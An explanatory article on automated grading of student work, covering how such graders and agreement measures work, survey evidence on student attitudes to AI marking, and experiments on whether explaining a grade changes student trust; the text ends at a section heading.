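# Student trust in AI-generated grades and the effect of explaining the score

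## How machines grade student work and what an explanation of a grade can contain

Automated grading uses software to score student work, such as essays, short answers, proofs or explanations of code. Marking by hand is slow and expensive, and human markers tire, shift their standards and disagree with one another. Researchers have been trying to automate part of the job since the 1960s. Early programs counted properties of the text. Most new ones use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which can also write comments to go with the score.

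An automated grader here means any software that assigns a score to student work, and a rubric is the written list of criteria and score levels that people or programs use to grade it. A student who gets a grade from an automated grader may accept it, resent it, ignore it or use it to improve the next draft. Researchers often propose explaining the grade to earn the student's trust, but "explaining" can mean anything from one general sentence about the software to a detailed account of a single essay. What an explanation can contain depends partly on how the software arrived at the score.

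### Three kinds of automated grader

The oldest kind turns an essay into a list of measurements. Project Essay Grade, the 1960s system that began the field, worked this way, and so does e-rater, which the American testing organisation ETS has had in operation since 1999. ETS's *e-rater® Scoring Engine* lists the measurements, among them the proportion of grammar and usage errors, the complexity of the vocabulary, and scores for organisation and development. To build such a grader, developers collect essays that people have already scored, measure each one, and fit a statistical model that finds the weights that best reproduce the human scores. In the simplest case the model is a weighted sum:

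score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the measurements of one essay, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The weights then stay fixed, and every new essay goes through the same formula, so anyone who has these values can recalculate a score by hand. But the measurements are only proxies for good writing. ETS concedes in *How does the e-rater engine compare to human raters?* that e-rater "doesn't have the ability to read", and recommends it for tasks that reward writing quality rather than the correctness of the claims. A fluent essay full of invented statistics might score well.

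In the 2010s, developers began to let neural networks find their own features, as Uto (2026) recounts in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*. They usually start with a network such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and train it on essays with human scores. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the difference between its predicted scores and the human ones. After enough rounds, the network can score new essays. This method requires a supply of scored answers, and the network picks up whatever habits the human markers had. It also leaves no short list of weights for a teacher to inspect, because the features are spread across millions of internal numbers.

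An LLM needs little or no such training. The developer writes a plain-language prompt containing the question, the rubric and perhaps some sample answers, then adds the student's work and asks for a score. Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders*, built a grader for questions that ask students to explain a piece of code in plain English. They told GPT-4 to act as a computer science teacher, gave it the question with correct and incorrect sample answers, and tested how often it graded real student responses correctly. Small choices in the prompt can matter, so developers test many. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models on one collection of student responses.

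### Measuring agreement with human graders

Developers usually judge a grader by comparing its scores with those of human markers on the same work. The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of essays on which the two scores match. It ignores the size of the misses, and it can flatter a grader when most essays get the same score. For this reason most research reports quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which penalises large misses much more than small ones and corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. *How well can LLMs Grade Essays in Arabic?* (2025) gives the weights. In full:

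QWK = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

N is the number of possible scores. Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays to which the human gave score i and the machine gave score j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected if someone randomly shuffled the machine's scores among the essays. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In an invented class of ten essays scored from 1 to 4, the teacher gives two 1s, three 2s, three 3s and two 4s. Grader A matches the teacher on eight essays but gives one of the 1s a 2 and one of the 4s a 3. Its average squared gap from the teacher is 0.2. Pairing the same scores at random would give an average of 1.7, so QWK is 1 − 0.2/1.7, or 0.88. Grader B also matches on eight essays but gives one of the 1s a 4 and one of the 4s a 1. Its average squared gap is 1.8, against 2.1 for random pairing, so its QWK is 0.14.

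Suppose the teacher of another class gives nine 3s and one 2. Grader C gives the same number of each score but assigns the 2 to the wrong essay.

| Invented grader | Exact agreement | Within one point | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two misses, each by one point | 80% | 100% | 0.88 |
| B: two misses, each by three points | 80% | 80% | 0.14 |
| C: two misses by one point, scores bunched together | 80% | 100% | −0.11 |

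*Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) uses the conventional bands for QWK, in which 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". These bands need care because a grader can have a low QWK without making large errors. Grader C is never off by more than one point, yet its QWK is below zero. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) therefore reports both QWK and adjacent agreement, the share of scores within one point.

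Human scores also contain errors, which limits how high QWK can go. Uto treats each human score as a true score plus random error, and defines reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between essays. Suppose that share is 68% for a single marker. Averaging two markers' scores halves the error variance, which raises the share to about 81%. A grader that always gave the true score would reach a QWK of about √0.81 = 0.90 against the averaged scores. A grader as error-prone as one marker would reach about √(0.68 × 0.81) = 0.74, while the two markers would have a QWK of roughly 0.68 with each other. A grader with a QWK between 0.68 and 0.74 would therefore agree with the averaged scores better than the markers agree with each other, but still make more errors than a single marker.

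High agreement between machine and human scores doesn't show that the grade measures the right thing. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Breakpoints in iterative development and interdisciplinary collaboration of AI-driven automated assessment* that the scores can correlate even when the machine responds to different qualities than human graders do. For example, if longer essays in a class also tend to be better argued, a program that gives higher scores to longer essays will seem to judge argument well until students start padding their work.

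### One essay, five disclosures

In a hypothetical example, a student writes an essay arguing that the city should make its buses free. The rubric awards up to 4 marks for the claim, 4 for evidence and 2 for language. The grader gives the essay 3 for the claim, 1 for evidence and 2 for language, a total of 6 out of 10. The student expected 9, so the expectation gap, which is the expected grade minus the grade received, is 3 marks.

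| Form of disclosure | What the student reads |
|---|---|
| Bare score | Your grade is 6 out of 10. |
| Procedural explanation | A language model graded your essay. It compares each essay with the course rubric and with sample essays that teachers have scored. |
| Accuracy statement | On 200 earlier essays, this grader came within one point of the teacher's grade 170 times. |
| Feature attribution | Average essay: 7.0. Length +0.4; vocabulary +0.3; few spelling errors +0.3; few linking words −0.8; few references to sources −1.2. Your grade: 6.0. |
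| Scoring reason | Claim 3/4: you take a clear position but do not discuss who would pay. Evidence 1/4: your only support is "Everyone I know would take the bus if it were free", which is a personal impression. Passenger figures from a city that dropped its fares would earn up to two more marks. Language 2/2: clear and correct. |

No single grader would naturally produce all five, because the attribution requires a program that works from measurements and the scoring reason requires one that can write.

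A procedural explanation describes how the grader works in general. Every student receives the same explanation, so it cannot help a student understand why they lost marks, but it may still make the grade seem fairer. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) draws on procedural justice theory, which holds that people can accept an unwelcome result if they consider the process just. Its experiment used peer grades adjusted by an algorithm, and the procedural explanation described the adjustment as a correction for harsh and lenient markers. Like many such explanations, it therefore also gave students a reason to consider the procedure fair.

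An accuracy statement describes how the grader performed on other people's work. In the example, the grader missed 30 times in 200, and the student can't tell whether this 6 is one of those misses. Some systems show a confidence figure for the individual score, which comes closer to answering the student's question but still doesn't explain the score.

The feature attribution shows how much each measured property of this essay moved its score up or down from some starting point. Kumar and Boulanger's *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring* (2020) also reports the range of values on each feature that pushes a score higher or lower. A student could act on these ranges, but adding linking words, for example, might raise the score without improving the argument.

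Only the scoring reason states why this particular essay lost marks, in the terms of the rubric and with a sentence the student can check. It is also the form of explanation that most needs checking, because an LLM generates the reason as more text, which may not match what actually produced the score. Researchers call the degree of match faithfulness. In *Interpretability from the Ground Up*, Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025) tried to build faithfulness into a scoring system, AnalyticScore, from the start. It uses an LLM to draw up a list of at most 15 ideas from student answers, and then to mark each idea as present, partly present or absent in a new answer. A formula, rather than the LLM, then calculates the score by adding up a fixed weight for each mark and comparing the total with a set of thresholds. A teacher who thinks the software overlooked an idea can change that mark and recalculate,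 and the student can see what the score would have been.

Experiments rarely test these forms one at a time. Orgill and colleagues gave their treatment group a procedural explanation, a short quiz on it, and an accuracy statement for every question. Conijn, Kahr and Snijders (2023), in *The Effects of Explanations in Automated Essay Scoring Systems on Student Trust*, tested a general explanation and an accuracy statement as separate conditions. Neither study gave the treated students alone a new reason for their score. An explanation can also change the source label, meaning what students learn about who or what produced the grade. The procedural explanation in the table reveals that a language model graded the work, but the bare score does not, so an experiment comparing them would change both the label and the explanation. Orgill and colleagues avoided this by telling the control group,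 too, that an AI was grading them.

### Practice grades and grades that count

Summative assessment counts towards a result, such as a course grade or a university place, while formative assessment is for practice and improvement. Kim and colleagues argue that students need a different kind of explanation for each. For a summative grade, the student or a representative needs to be able to trace the decision and find any error. For a formative grade, the student needs to see how far the work falls short of the goal and some way to improve it.

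The scoring reason for the bus essay could serve both purposes, but the student would use different parts of it. On a practice draft, the student would use the suggestion about passenger figures. If the 6 is final, the student would use the claim that the essay has only one piece of support, because they can refute it by pointing to a second. Refuting it helps little unless someone considers the objection, so human review, in which a person checks and can change the score an automated grader proposes, is important in summative use.

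### Trust, fairness, willingness and uptake

A student's trust in a grader is confidence that the grader is accurate and fair. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The wider literature on automation follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines trust as an attitude held by someone who depends on an agent in an uncertain situation and could end up worse off. The paper places trust in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

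The chain helps separate outcomes that studies of grading often treat as one. Perceived fairness is a belief about whether the grader applied the right criteria to the student's work, and the same criteria to everyone's. A student may think the 6 is correct and still find it unfair that no teacher looked at the essay. Willingness to accept machine grading is an intention, and it depends on the stakes. Many students might welcome an instant score on a draft but refuse the same program in a final exam. Orgill and colleagues used separate survey items for accuracy, helpfulness and willingness to have the grader mark a test, which makes it possible to see whether one changes without the others.

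Kizilcec instead averaged four ratings into a single trust index. Participants rated how well they understood the calculation, how fair and how accurate they found the process, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. The four ratings were closely correlated, which is the usual statistical justification for averaging. But the index could stay the same if a participant understood the calculation better and thought the process less fair.

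Uptake is what a student does with feedback, such as making a suggested revision. Carless and Boud (2018), in *The development of student feedback literacy*, define feedback as a process in which learners make sense of information and use it to improve. On this view, a comment that nobody uses is ineffective, however convincing it was. Using a comment takes motivation, skill and a chance to act, and comments that arrive with the final grade at the end of a course often come too late for students to act on them. The student who wrote the bus essay may fully accept the point about evidence but have no next draft in which to apply it.

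Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, distinguish trust from reliance, the act of depending on a system's output. They note that people may also rely on a system they do not trust because they are short of time. A student might add the passenger figures only because the same program will grade the next version. Researchers therefore cannot easily infer uptake from a trust questionnaire or trust from a revision.

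### Why more trust is not always better

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the grader is. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds a system's abilities and "distrust" for trust that falls short of them. If a careful teacher would also have given the bus essay a 6, a student who dismisses the grade ignores good advice about evidence. If the program missed a passage citing a transport survey and the teacher would have given an 8, a student who trusts the grade loses two marks and may rewrite a sound paragraph.

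Well-calibrated trust can also differ from one function of a system to another, which Lee and See call functional specificity. If the program judges language well and evidence badly, a sensible student accepts the 2 out of 2 for language and queries the 1 out of 4 for evidence. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) applies similar reasoning to teaching about AI, which it says should recalibrate students' reliance and not simply raise their trust.

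An experiment in which an explanation raises trust does not necessarily show that the explanation helped students. A fluent reason can accompany a wrong score as easily as a right one, and if it makes students equally confident in both, it leaves some of them worse off. In their survey, *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, on the grounds that nobody can judge a rise in trust without knowing what the system can do. To show that explanations improve calibration, a grading study would need to include scores known to be right and scores known to be wrong, and check whether the explanation helped students tell them apart.

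## What students say about being graded by AI

Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) report in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* that 95% of UK undergraduates use AI, up from 66% in 2024. The research company Savanta polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates for the survey in December 2025. Of these, 94% had used AI to help with assessed work, most often to explain a concept (61%) or summarise an article (49%).

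Jim Dickinson, who covers students' unions for the British higher-education website Wonkhe, writes in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that students in surveys tend to be "vehemently opposed" to letting academics use AI in marking.

The two attitudes are compatible, because a student can discard a chatbot's bad explanation of a concept but cannot discard a grade. According to Times Higher Education's *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (2026), a King's College London survey found that 85% of students who use AI had noticed problems with it. Many students also already worry about software that judges them. In Stephenson and Armstrong's poll, 42% said that the risk of being accused of cheating made them less likely to use AI, and one student described avoiding certain words in essays in case they "flag up as AI". That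 worry may well affect how students see automated graders, though Stephenson and Armstrong did not test the connection.

### Marking exams and checking the marks

Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, commissions a regular survey of attitudes to GCSEs and A levels, the national exams that students usually take at 16 and 18. In the wave Ofqual published in July 2020, YouGov asked people whether they would be happy for AI to mark these exams and, separately, to check the accuracy of the marking. YouGov's *Perceptions of AS/A level, GCSE and Applied General qualifications in England* (2020) gives an effective sample of 2,251 across seven groups, including teachers, parents, employers and 263 young people.

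| Proposed role for AI | All respondents: agree | All respondents: disagree | Young people: agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark the exams | 26% | 51% | 36% |
| Check the accuracy of the marking | 42% | 34% | 53% |

The figures for disagreement and the 53% come from Say (2020), *Ofqual survey shows mixed attitudes to AI in exam marking*. The 36% comes from the education magazine Tes. A label on YouGov's own chart gives 26% for young people, but that is almost certainly a misprint, because 26% is the overall average and the same label describes young people as keener than any other group.

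YouGov collected these results before ChatGPT existed, when few respondents could have seen a program write a sensible comment on an essay. The latest wave of Ofqual's *Perceptions of A levels, GCSEs and other qualifications* (2026) was carried out in November and December 2025, and its sample included 295 young people, but its only questions about technology concern exams taken on screen. The share of young people who thought on-screen exams would be fairer rose from 34% to 47% between two successive waves, and has stayed between 44% and 47% since. Opinion on AI marking could have shifted as much in the six years since YouGov's survey, in either direction.

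In the same wave, only 46% of all respondents agreed that GCSE marking is accurate. Opposition to AI marking in such surveys therefore doesn't necessarily come from great confidence in human examiners.

A more recent YouGov poll, conducted in 2025 for Cambridge University Press and Assessment, did cover AI marking, but its 2,221 respondents were adults from the general public. Tes reported that almost two-thirds opposed teachers using AI to mark coursework. In the same poll, 59% accepted teachers using AI for administrative work, so these adults objected more to AI marking than to the technology itself.

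### What the question leaves out

Dickinson sets the student surveys aside because their questions about AI marking don't specify what kind. Respondents have to guess whether the work is a practice quiz or a final exam, and whether any human will look at it. They also don't learn whether the software would make marking more consistent, or what else the university could do with the money it now spends on human markers. Dickinson writes that students "need a conversation, not boxes to tick".

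Ofqual's figures from 2020 give this objection some support. Young people were 17 percentage points more willing to let AI check exam marks than to let it award them. Such a large difference from a small change in wording suggests that people assume a role for the human when the question doesn't specify one. A university could therefore get quite different results from the same students depending on which version it asked.

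### Making students choose

Researchers can partly answer the objection by describing the marking arrangements in detail and asking students to choose between them. *AI-assisted marking in higher education*, a study in the University of Melbourne's repository, did this with 340 students. Each student chose repeatedly between assessment options that differed in who did the marking (a human, AI alone or a hybrid of the two), whether the marking recognised creativity, whether there was objective evidence that it was reliable, whether the feedback was aggregated, and how quickly the feedback arrived.

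This method, called choice-based conjoint analysis, never asks students how much they care about each attribute. People answer that question badly, since everyone can say that everything matters. The researchers instead assume that each level of each attribute has some value to the student, and that an option's appeal is the sum of these values:

V = v(marker) + v(creativity) + v(reliability) + v(feedback) + v(speed)

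Students do not always pick the option with the higher total, because they get distracted or care about things that the description leaves out. The usual model therefore turns the totals into a probability. The chance that a student picks option A over option B is

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

The invented values below show how this works for one choice.

| Attribute | Option A | Value | Option B | Value |
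|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Hybrid | +1.0 | AI only | −1.6 |
| Creativity | Not recognised | −0.6 | Recognised | +0.6 |
| Reliability evidence | Provided | +0.5 | Provided | +0.5 |
| Feedback | Aggregated | +0.2 | Aggregated | +0.2 |
| Speed | Two weeks | −0.2 | Two days | +0.2 |
| Total | | 0.9 | | −0.1 |

Option A is ahead by 1.0, which gives it about a 73% chance of being chosen, even though option B is faster and recognises creativity. In a real study, researchers have only the choices, so they look for the values that make those choices most likely. They can do this because the attributes vary separately. For example, if students keep choosing hybrid marking whether it is fast or slow, speed can't be the reason.

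One student's choices are too few to estimate all of these values precisely. The Melbourne study used hierarchical Bayesian estimation, which treats each student's values as a draw from a wider population. This uses everyone's choices to make each student's estimate more stable, while still allowing students to differ.

An attribute's weight is usually the gap between its best and worst levels, divided by the sum of the gaps for all attributes. In the invented example, the gap for the marker is 2.6 out of a total of 5.6, or 46%. The weight therefore depends on the levels the researchers happened to include. If the slowest option had been two months instead of two weeks, the gap for speed might have been 2.0 instead of 0.4, and the marker's weight would have dropped to 36% with no change in how students felt about AI.

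In the Melbourne study, the type of marker mattered most to students, who consistently preferred hybrid marking and strongly rejected AI alone. Recognition of creativity and evidence of reliability came next, both with large positive effects. Aggregated feedback and faster turnaround also made an option more attractive, but these effects were smaller and varied between students. Students who had enrolled for new learning experiences cared particularly about recognition of creativity, while those who had enrolled for self-development or out of obligation cared more about fast, aggregated feedback.

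Students were more willing to choose a marking arrangement that came with reliability evidence, which is close to an accuracy statement. This result is directly relevant to whether explanations help, but the students chose from descriptions and none received a grade, so the study can't show whether an accuracy statement would make a disappointing mark easier to accept. It also didn't test giving students the reasons for a score.

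The experiment addresses Dickinson's point about human involvement, since every option stated who would mark. To get a human into the process, students also sometimes had to give up speed or something else they wanted. The most useful thing the experiment adds to the polls is that students were still reluctant about AI marking on its own after both improvements, so their reluctance isn't only a product of vague questions.

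Several of the objections still stand, though. The five attributes did not include the stakes, so the results don't show whether students who rejected AI-only marking would also reject it for a practice draft. They did not include money either, so the experiment didn't test Dickinson's trade-off between paying markers and paying for other things. "Hybrid" could mean a lecturer who reads every essay with some help from software, or one who approves a list of proposed marks. Students may have pictured something closer to the first, which human review may or may not give them. Finally, the experiment measured preferences only between kinds of marking, so a student who prefers hybrid marking to AI alone could still prefer AI alone to no feedback, which is often the real alternative for a draft.

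### Two sets of comments on one project

A small American study came closer to real grading conditions. In *Humanizing AI Grading*, Riahi, Storozhevykh and Cateté (2026) studied 27 students on an undergraduate computer science course at North Carolina State University. The students had built a final project in a block-based programming language, in which people assemble programs from ready-made pieces. After teaching assistants had graded the projects and given comments, the researchers had ChatGPT grade them with the same rubric. The teaching assistants then sent students the AI's version along with a survey.

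Students rated the AI's grading highly when they considered it by itself. On a five-point scale, it averaged 4.2 for fairness, 4.12 for clarity and transparency, 4.08 for consistency and 4.03 for trust. But when they compared it with the assistant's grading, 60% said the assistant had been fairer and 55% trusted the assistant more, while 57% found the AI's comments clearer and more transparent.

Students can honestly give both sets of answers, since the average of 4.2 means that they thought the AI fair and the comparison means that many thought the assistant fairer. A university that ran only the first half of this survey would conclude that its students were content with AI grading, and it would conclude the opposite from the second half alone. Polls about AI that include no point of comparison likewise can't show whether people would prefer an alternative.

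The AI also tended to give higher grades. Students usually like a generous grader, so a preference for the stricter assistant suggests that something other than the mark influenced them. But the evidence is patchy, because the AI wasn't generous to everyone. One student complained of getting 29 out of 68 for a project that seemed to meet most of the requirements, and said the AI had listed features as missing when they were there. Another liked the AI partly because it gave a higher score. It would help to compare the answers of students who gained from the AI with those of students who lost, but with 27 people each group would be small.

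The AI gave separate feedback for each part of the rubric. One student felt that the grading was fairer and more accountable because the AI pointed to specific examples in the code when it took marks off. As the theory would predict, this student used these scoring reasons to check the deductions. Others used theirs to find errors, and concluded that the AI had graded surface features or overlooked large parts of the project. Some preferred the assistants because they knew about requirements that weren't in the rubric, or had seen how much effort a student had made. The same kind of explanation raised one student's confidence and lowered another's, perhaps for good reason in both cases. This is roughly what calibrated trust would look like, but we can't confirm this from the study without an independent check on which grades were right.

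The study's design limits what these percentages can show. With 27 students, each one accounts for almost four percentage points, and the margin of error around the 60% is about 18 points each way. All the students knew which feedback came from the AI, and they had received the assistant's feedback first. Only the assistant's grade counted, which may have made students more relaxed about the AI's. They all received the AI's reasons along with its scores, so the study cannot separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the grade.

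### Why students want a person

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, from a Cambridge-led project, reports on nine focus groups with 11 students and 14 staff in psychology, where essays make up much of the degree. The participants came from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan. They discussed AI in marking and looked at examples of feedback, some written by people and some by AI.

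Students worried about more than accuracy. Participants described assessment as part of a "social contract", in which students put effort into an essay and someone who knows the subject takes it seriously. Some said they would feel "cheated" if AI marked their work. One student from Manchester Metropolitan imagined working hard on an essay, getting terrible feedback from an AI and feeling that the work had not reached "anyone of importance". A statement about the AI's accuracy would not address this student's concern, because even if its grades matched the lecturer's perfectly, the lecturer would not have read the essay.

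Participants also judged humans and machines by different standards. Many accepted that two lecturers might give different marks, and some welcomed it, but they were less tolerant when AI and a human disagreed. This may be unfair to the software, or it may be reasonable, since a lecturer who disagrees with a colleague can defend the mark in conversation. Still, participants found it hard to tell which of the sample comments came from a person, and when they found out, they disagreed about which were better. Some thought that calling the software a specialised marking tool for psychology essays, with high reliability, would inspire more confidence than the words "AI marking". That suggests the source label itself affects trust, whatever the quality of the feedback.

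Eleven volunteers from one subject can't show how common these feelings are, and the views of staff and students often appear together. But the discussions are closer than a poll to the conversation Dickinson wants, and OpRaise similarly concluded that consultations would be more productive if they dealt with concrete scenarios. The project describes three, in which AI gives a second mark to check the human one, assists a human marker, or marks everything while a human reviews a sample. Participants accepted AI in supporting roles but did not endorse it as the sole marker.

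### Lesotho, South Africa and South Korea

Much of this evidence comes from rich English-speaking countries. The largest study from elsewhere, Ayanwale's *Building Trust in AI-Powered Assessment Through Explainable Machine Learning Models* (2025), is less informative about grading than its title suggests. Ayanwale surveyed 850 undergraduates at the National University of Lesotho who had used its online learning system, Thuto, for at least two semesters. The 55 questionnaire items covered 11 topics, including AI literacy, awareness of ethics, confidence with digital tools and views on feedback. Ayanwale then matched the answers to each student's record and trained three models to predict whether the student had passed or failed. The best model was right 73.7% of the time.

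Ayanwale explained the model's predictions with SHAP and DALEX, two feature attribution methods, which calculate which answers did most to move a prediction towards a pass or a fail. The strongest predictors were finding feedback useful, taking part in discussions and feeling confident with digital tools. An administrator might use this to decide which students need support, but it doesn't explain to a student why an essay got a 6. A survey taken at one point in time also can't show that explanations increased anyone's trust. Useful feedback may help students pass, or students who do well may be more likely to find their feedback useful. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the pass rate, since a model can do well by predicting the more common result for everybody.

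In *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, Copeland (2026), a quality assurance manager at a London business school, cites research with South African and South Korean students as examples of a wider finding that students often distrust AI to grade their work. Copeland doesn't describe the samples or give percentages. This brief mention suggests that the reluctance extends beyond Britain and Australia, but it doesn't show whether it is stronger or weaker in those countries, or which kind of grading the students had in mind.

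### From opinions to behaviour

All of these studies record what students say, and there is good reason to expect them to act differently. Researchers on automation describe attitudes as shaping intentions and intentions as shaping behaviour, but circumstances can keep people from acting as they intend. In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026), 92% of the American students surveyed agreed that using AI is harmful to writing, yet the same students reported using it extensively, including for tasks that are likely to harm learning. In the King's College London survey, fewer than half of students said they regularly checked what AI produced, even though most users had found mistakes in it.

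Attitudes and behaviour can also converge as a technology becomes familiar. Stephenson and Armstrong ask students which uses of AI in assessed work they find acceptable and which they have tried. In 2024, the share who found a use acceptable was on average 16 percentage points higher than the share who had tried it. By 2026 the difference was four points, though the list of uses had changed a little. The views of students who have never had an AI grade may similarly shift once they have had several. They could come to accept the software, or a few bad marks could confirm their doubts.

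Grading differs from these examples because students rarely get to choose their marker. A student who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, but one who rejects AI marking in a survey will usually receive the AI's grade anyway. Any reluctance would then have to show in other ways, such as an appeal, less effort on the next essay or unread comments. OpRaise's participants agreed that losing the human element could also stop students attending. A university could test this prediction by comparing attendance and appeals on courses with and without AI marking.

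## Experiments that changed how much students were told about the grader

Experiments can show whether an explanation changes students' opinions, whereas surveys only record the opinions students already hold. Researchers choose at random which students receive an explanation, then compare the groups. Since the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a large difference probably comes from the explanation. Several teams have done this with graded work, and their results seem to conflict. Some explanations raised trust, some had no effect, and in one experiment a longer explanation removed the apparent benefit of a shorter one. Much of the disagreement arises because the teams gave students different things to read and asked them different questions afterwards.

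### Two theories about a disappointing grade

*Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* (Chai, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies research on workplace fairness to grading. That research distinguishes several reasons why people accept or resent a decision. Distributive justice concerns the result, especially how it compares with what other people received. Procedural justice concerns the method that led to the result. Informational justice concerns whether the decision-maker gave adequate and honest reasons for it. A student with 6 out of 10 might think the mark too low, accept that the rubric was sensible, and still object that nobody explained why they lost four marks.

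Most experiments on grading rely on procedural justice research, whose central finding, the fair process effect, is that people react less negatively to a bad result when the process is fair. In *Experimental insight into the fair process effect and its boundary conditions*, Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023) found limits to this effect when they varied the procedure in a legal setting and measured trust in judges. The procedure affected trust among participants who put little of the blame for their case's outcome on external causes. The effect was weaker and not statistically significant among those who blamed external causes more. If grading works the same way, explaining the procedure will affect trust least among students who are already sure that the software is at fault, but this is a guess because a court case is very different from an essay.

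Expectation violation should also affect who pays attention to an explanation. When a result is roughly what people expected, they tend to rely on a general impression and skim whatever comes with it, but they look for a justification when the result surprises them. An explanation should therefore matter mainly to students whose grade was worse than they expected.

Kizilcec combined the two theories after watching a dispute in a large university class. Each teaching assistant had graded a different group of students, and the students with harsher graders were upset. They calmed down when the instructor promised a statistical adjustment to make the grades fair, but were upset again when the instructor announced the original grades alongside the adjusted ones. Kizilcec hypothesized that describing the process would restore the trust of disappointed students, and that further detail about the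 outcome would destroy it.

### Peer grades with and without an explanation

Kizilcec tested this in 2016 on Coursera, a platform for online courses. Learners submitted an essay, graded it themselves and received grades from several classmates, which software then combined. The course certificate depended on these grades. The analysis covered 103 of the 120 participants, excluding 17 who had not graded their own essay or had handed it in too late.

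The software used a method called expectation maximisation to correct for classmates who marked harshly, generously or carelessly. It estimates the grade each essay deserves, then uses those estimates to work out how harsh and how reliable each marker is. It uses those figures to improve the grade estimates, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Suppose three classmates give an essay 5, 7 and 9, and the software estimates that the first marks one point too low and the third marks two points too high. The corrected grades are 6, 7 and 7, and if all three markers are rated equally reliable, the final grade is their average, about 6.7.

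Kizilcec randomly assigned the learners to three levels of disclosure. The 39 in the first group saw only their grade, described as the one they had received from their peers. The 34 in the second group also read that the software had adjusted it for their peers' "bias and accuracy in grading", using "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades". The 30 in the third group read the same explanation and also saw the raw grade each peer had given them and how the software had adjusted it.

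On the same web page, learners answered the four questions that made up the trust index, which ran from 0 to 6. Kizilcec counted learners as disappointed if the grade they had given themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

| What learners saw | Trust when disappointed | Trust when not disappointed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 | 1.16 |
| Grade and procedural explanation | 3.72 | 3.70 | −0.02 |
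| Grade, explanation and raw peer grades | 2.77 | 3.89 | 1.12 |

Disappointment went with lower trust in the first and third groups but not in the second. This pattern is an interaction, meaning that the link between disappointment and trust differed with how much students were told. The trust gap associated with disappointment was 1.16 points in the first group and −0.02 in the second, a difference of 1.18 points. If disclosure had no influence on this gap, chance would produce variation this large across the three groups about 3.5% of the time.

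Among learners who saw only a grade, trust was also lower when the disappointment was larger. The correlation between the expectation gap and trust was −0.59, so the gap accounts for about 35% of the variation in trust. With the raw grades the correlation was −0.55, and with the procedural explanation alone, the gap and trust were unrelated.

Kizilcec offers two possible reasons why the raw grades did harm. They may have confused learners, since those who saw them said they understood the system less well than those who got only the explanation. Or they may have shifted attention from the process back to the result. For example, with the invented essay above, a learner who expected a 9 could see that one classmate had agreed, and that the software had then taken two points off that classmate's grade.

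### What 103 learners can show

Kizilcec concludes that trust has a bell-shaped relationship with transparency, and that designers should therefore disclose neither too little nor too much. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table.

The groups were small, and the analysis split each into disappointed and contented learners. The published test statistics imply that about 20 learners in the grade-only group and 15 in the raw-grades group were disappointed. Kizilcec's tests compare disappointed learners with contented ones at each level of disclosure, but the claim that the explanation restored trust requires comparing disappointed learners with and without it. Their trust was 0.70 points higher with the explanation. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, assuming that half of the middle group was disappointed, gives a margin of error of about 0.8 points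 either way. The evidence that the raw grades reduced trust is slightly stronger, with a difference of 0.95 points and a similar margin.

The explanation closed the gap partly by raising trust among disappointed learners, but about two fifths of the change came from contented learners, whose trust was 0.48 points lower with the explanation than without it. Kizilcec's view is that disclosure made no difference to contented learners. The margin of error is about 0.6 points, so the result is consistent with either no effect or a real loss of trust.

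Research outside education gives some reason to expect explanations to affect students differently. In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) tested a program they had built to estimate how positive or negative people's writing about their own experiences was. One version showed only an overall meter. The other also coloured each word by its effect on the estimate, which amounts to a feature attribution for the user's own text. The estimates were off by about 16 points on a 100-point scale on average, so users could see plenty of mistakes. The colouring reassured users whom the estimate had surprised, and made the program seem more accurate to them. It led users who already had a settled idea of how the program worked to fixate on its flaws and see it as less accurate.

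The contented learners in Kizilcec's study may have reacted similarly. Until they read about bias and accuracy, they had no particular reason to think that the grades their classmates gave needed correcting. Some caution was justified, because in an earlier trial of peer grading in an online course, which Kizilcec cites, 66% of the median peer grades fell within 10% of the instructor's grade and the rest were further off.

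Kizilcec proposes offering the explanation to people whose result has surprised them. That would suit a university that wants fewer complaints, but it would do little for students who accept a wrong grade because it matches what they expected. The experiment also can't show how explanations affect students who score higher than they expected, since very few learners had graded themselves too low.

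Two features of the design also limit how far the result applies to AI grading. Classmates marked the essays and the software only adjusted their marks, so the trust index partly measured trust in classmates. The experiment also randomized what each learner read, but not who was disappointed. People who overrate their own essays may trust graders less for other reasons, such as a low opinion of their classmates.

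### Explanations of an essay grader that changed nothing

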